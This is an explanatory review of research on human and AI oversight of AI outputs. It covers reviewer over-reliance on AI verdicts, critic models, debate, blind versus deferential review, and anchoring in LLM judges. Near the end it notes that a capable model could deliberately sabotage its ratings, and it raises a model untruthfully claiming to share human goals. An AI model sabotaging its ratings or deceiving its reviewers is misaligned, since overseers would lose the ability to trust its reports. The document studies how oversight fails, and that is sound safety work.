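The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They ran ten experiments with separate groups of workers. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. One of the nine saw a debate between two full sets of output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

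The table shows how each form changed workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences. "Worse" in the last column means over-reliance.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
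| Reasoning or confidence, without a verdict (two forms) | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Verdict, evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing the AI's verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure caused clear over-reliance. When workers saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning, their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right in only about 45% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

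The estimated harm from showing a bare verdict was almost as large as that from showing a verdict with confidence, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. A safety team therefore shouldn't conclude from the table that a bare verdict is safe to display.

Search results with selected evidence produced the best overall accuracy, 73.3% compared with 67.3% without help. This was the only form of help that improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). But with nine forms tested, a result that strong would occur by chance roughly one time in six even if none of them worked, so the finding needs to be replicated. The result is plausible because, on these sentences, the AI's conclusion was often wrong while the web pages it had found could still be useful, and workers had to draw their own conclusion from those pages.

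Workers who judge from quotes the AI selected are still not fully independent of it. If the AI leaves out the one page that contradicts a sentence, a careful worker may approve the sentence even if they don't copy the AI's verdict. Workers in this experiment could do their own research, which gave them a way to find what the AI had missed.

In a further run, several people who saw the search results and evidence rated each sentence. Their majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining it with the AI's confident answers gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when the workers were unaided.

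### When raters gain practice

Part of that last improvement may come from experience. Workers from the earlier experiments could take part in the 91.3% run, while the 89.3% figure comes from the first round. By a third round, unaided workers from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their individual accuracy was 74.1%, close to the 75.1% accuracy of workers who had seen evidence in the 91.3% run.

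In the third round, the selected evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People who know a task better lose more accuracy when they adopt a verdict that is right only 60.5% of the time.

| Source of answers for the uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy in the third round |
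|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided workers | 90.3% |
| Workers with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Workers with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Displaying everything removed more than half of the gain from involving people. A team that tested its review screen on new reviewers and then kept it for years could have the same problem. The researchers call the benefit of combining people with AI a "moving target" because the raters and the models keep changing.

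### Later tests on safety tasks

This method suits fact-checking because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 items that included expert-level questions, long texts and deception. Combining human and GPT-5-mini judgments based on the model's confidence raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the model's own 68.9%. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, but the model's confidence didn't distinguish those items from the rest.

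Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the items where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting good suggestions.

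Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help on their safety tasks. One showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. The other used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions and fill in the answers for which its confidence was high.

| Accuracy | No help | Sonnet's candidates | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
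| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people correctly answered far fewer of the items that the models got wrong. When people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of items that they got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. As a result, even a perfect referee choosing between the human's and the model's answers could have reached only about 72% accuracy, instead of 78%.

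People who had help also recognized fewer unsafe plans and more safe ones. This may only reflect a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe, but a shift in that direction is bad for safety review.

When Sonnet's favorite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on the test of lying, and 16% did on a test of values. Both rates are worse than chance. The display didn't show which candidate Sonnet preferred, so people weren't just copying its first choice. The reasons for the favorite may have been more convincing, or the same wrong answer may appeal to both people and models.

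This is some of the most direct evidence on AI safety review, but Shi and colleagues did not treat the comparisons as proof of causation. The wrong answers also came from separate runs of the models, so the help on screen may sometimes have differed. On two of the datasets, the benchmark models could search the web, but the assistants could not.

### Critics and debates

Another approach is to have a model look for faults instead of giving a verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI called CriticGPT to write comments on errors in code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already in their answer box. They often deleted comments but added their own less often.

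The contractors' reviews written with CriticGPT covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But they covered no more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did by itself. The contractors mainly filtered its comments, which helps remove false alarms but does little about the bugs it misses.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated similar "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the gap must come from selecting answers that the critic had flagged, and some may come from persuasion. The researchers warn that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones,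 which could harm any model trained on the labels.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge has no single verdict to copy, so debate should protect independence better than advice from one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People first recorded their own answers to questions about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

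The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers had recruited about half of the participants for their false beliefs. Some of the rise may therefore come from people guessing again, which would move the group back toward 50%. But guessing would not take them above 50%, so the final 57.6% is a modest sign that the arguments helped.

The debate in Jain and colleagues' study neither helped nor hurt. Workers may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as any other form of help and came from a model that hadn't been trained to argue both sides. If they did, they kept their independence but got no benefit from the help. Some newer work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), uses debate to produce training signals with a model as the judge, so it provides little evidence about whether people stay independent.

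### The case for deferring

Reviewers who are right less often than a model will usually do best by accepting its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that any oversight method should have to beat this strategy. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by adopting its answers.

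A person with useful knowledge can still lose accuracy by counting evidence shared with the AI twice, as radiologists seemed to do with chest X-rays. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the expected error of someone who does this:

expected error = 1/T + 2 × λ × a / T²

Here a measures how informative the AI is, T is the total for the AI, the person and prior knowledge, and λ measures the overlap. If those three values are 3, 2 and 1, T is 6. With no overlap, the person's expected error is 0.17, below the AI's own error of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The person's error rises to 0.25 when λ reaches 0.5, and with any more overlap the person would do better to copy the AI.

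Copying the AI's answers hides its mistakes. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time, then had them research each question for about 20 minutes. The freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose during the research even when those answers were wrong, which suggests they were finding support for what they already believed. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, whether or not GPT-4 gave them a list of research questions.

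Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Deference would produce this pattern by pulling both weak and strong reviewers toward the AI's own score, but with so few people the result is only suggestive.

Hiding the answer may not be enough, because reviewers can sometimes guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. A reviewer who knows the model is usually right may lean toward believing it before reading any evidence.

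### When independence is worth the cost

Suppose an LLM judge labels 95% of 1,000 conversations correctly, and a blind reviewer, who can't see the judge's labels, gets 80% right, with errors unrelated to the judge's. A reviewer who always defers to the judge will be right 950 times but reveal none of its 50 mistakes. The blind reviewer will be right only 800 times but will disagree with the judge on 40 of its mistakes. The blind reviewer will also wrongly disagree on another 190 conversations, so someone has to reread all 230 disputed conversations to find the 40.

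When the judge and a reviewer disagree about an individual conversation, the team should usually side with the judge. Overruling the judge every time would make sense only if one of its mistakes did nearly five times as much harm as one of the reviewer's. Failing to flag working instructions for a weapon could easily do that much more harm, but mislabeling an insult probably would not.

Blind labels are more useful for measuring or correcting the judge, even though they are less accurate on average. The 40 mistakes might reveal a type of scam that the judge misclassifies in a million other conversations. The team can serve both goals by acting on the judge's answer and storing the blind label.

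As models improve, independent review takes more work for each mistake it finds. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer will find 8 of its 10 mistakes among 206 disputes, so the team must reread about 26 conversations to find each mistake, instead of 6. That number rises further if the reviewer and the judge make the same errors. At some point, a team with a limited budget may do better to have people look only at unusual or high-stakes conversations, plus a small random sample.

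Dropping the random sample altogether would be risky. A team knows that its judge is right 99% of the time only because people once checked it independently, and that figure may not hold after an update or for a new kind of attack. Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately sabotage its ratings. Its accuracy on ordinary items would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on items where it had a reason to mislead. They also argue that people must keep having a say on questions of human values, since what people want can change. Deferring to the model therefore makes most sense on familiar items with reversible consequences, where recent blind labels show that the model is better.

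### Using a second model as the check

Using a second model to check the first is cheaper than asking people, but a visible score can anchor a model too. In the main experiment of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. Some prompts included a line that labeled the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from the range below 4, the acceptance threshold.

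Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when the prompt included these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rating fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, while one small Llama model showed no clear change. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, a previous score of 1 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the mention of an earlier rejection may have affected the rating more than the score did. The attempt number may also have contributed.

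In the paper's test on messaging campaigns, GPT-4.1 repeated many of an older classifier's mistakes, and it corrected only half as large a share of them when it saw the wrong labels. Telling the model to ignore earlier scores kept planted wrong labels from lowering its accuracy in that test, but didn't reduce the effect of earlier scores on the 0-to-5 ratings in the one case tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that effect larger.

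A supplied score can change a model's reasons as well as its rating. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, had models review 98 pieces of health research on a scale from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the human experts' score, the models' scores became more accurate. When the experts' score corrected a rating that had been too low, the written review also tended to mention more strengths and fewer weaknesses. A reader could mistake such a review for a separate argument for the score.

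Preiss and Yang point out that the models rarely just copied the supplied score. Across all four possible supplied scores, the final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from a model that ignored it. A team therefore can't rule out anchoring by checking that its second model sometimes disagrees with the first.

Giving the second model the conversation without the first model's score, label or explanation removes the anchor. It doesn't remove the errors that models share, so agreement between the two is still weak evidence.

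Letting models discuss their answers can also undo their independence. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 prompted to hold either true or false beliefs. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority switched sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A team that uses several models as a check should therefore choose different ones and record each model's answer before showing it the others' answers.
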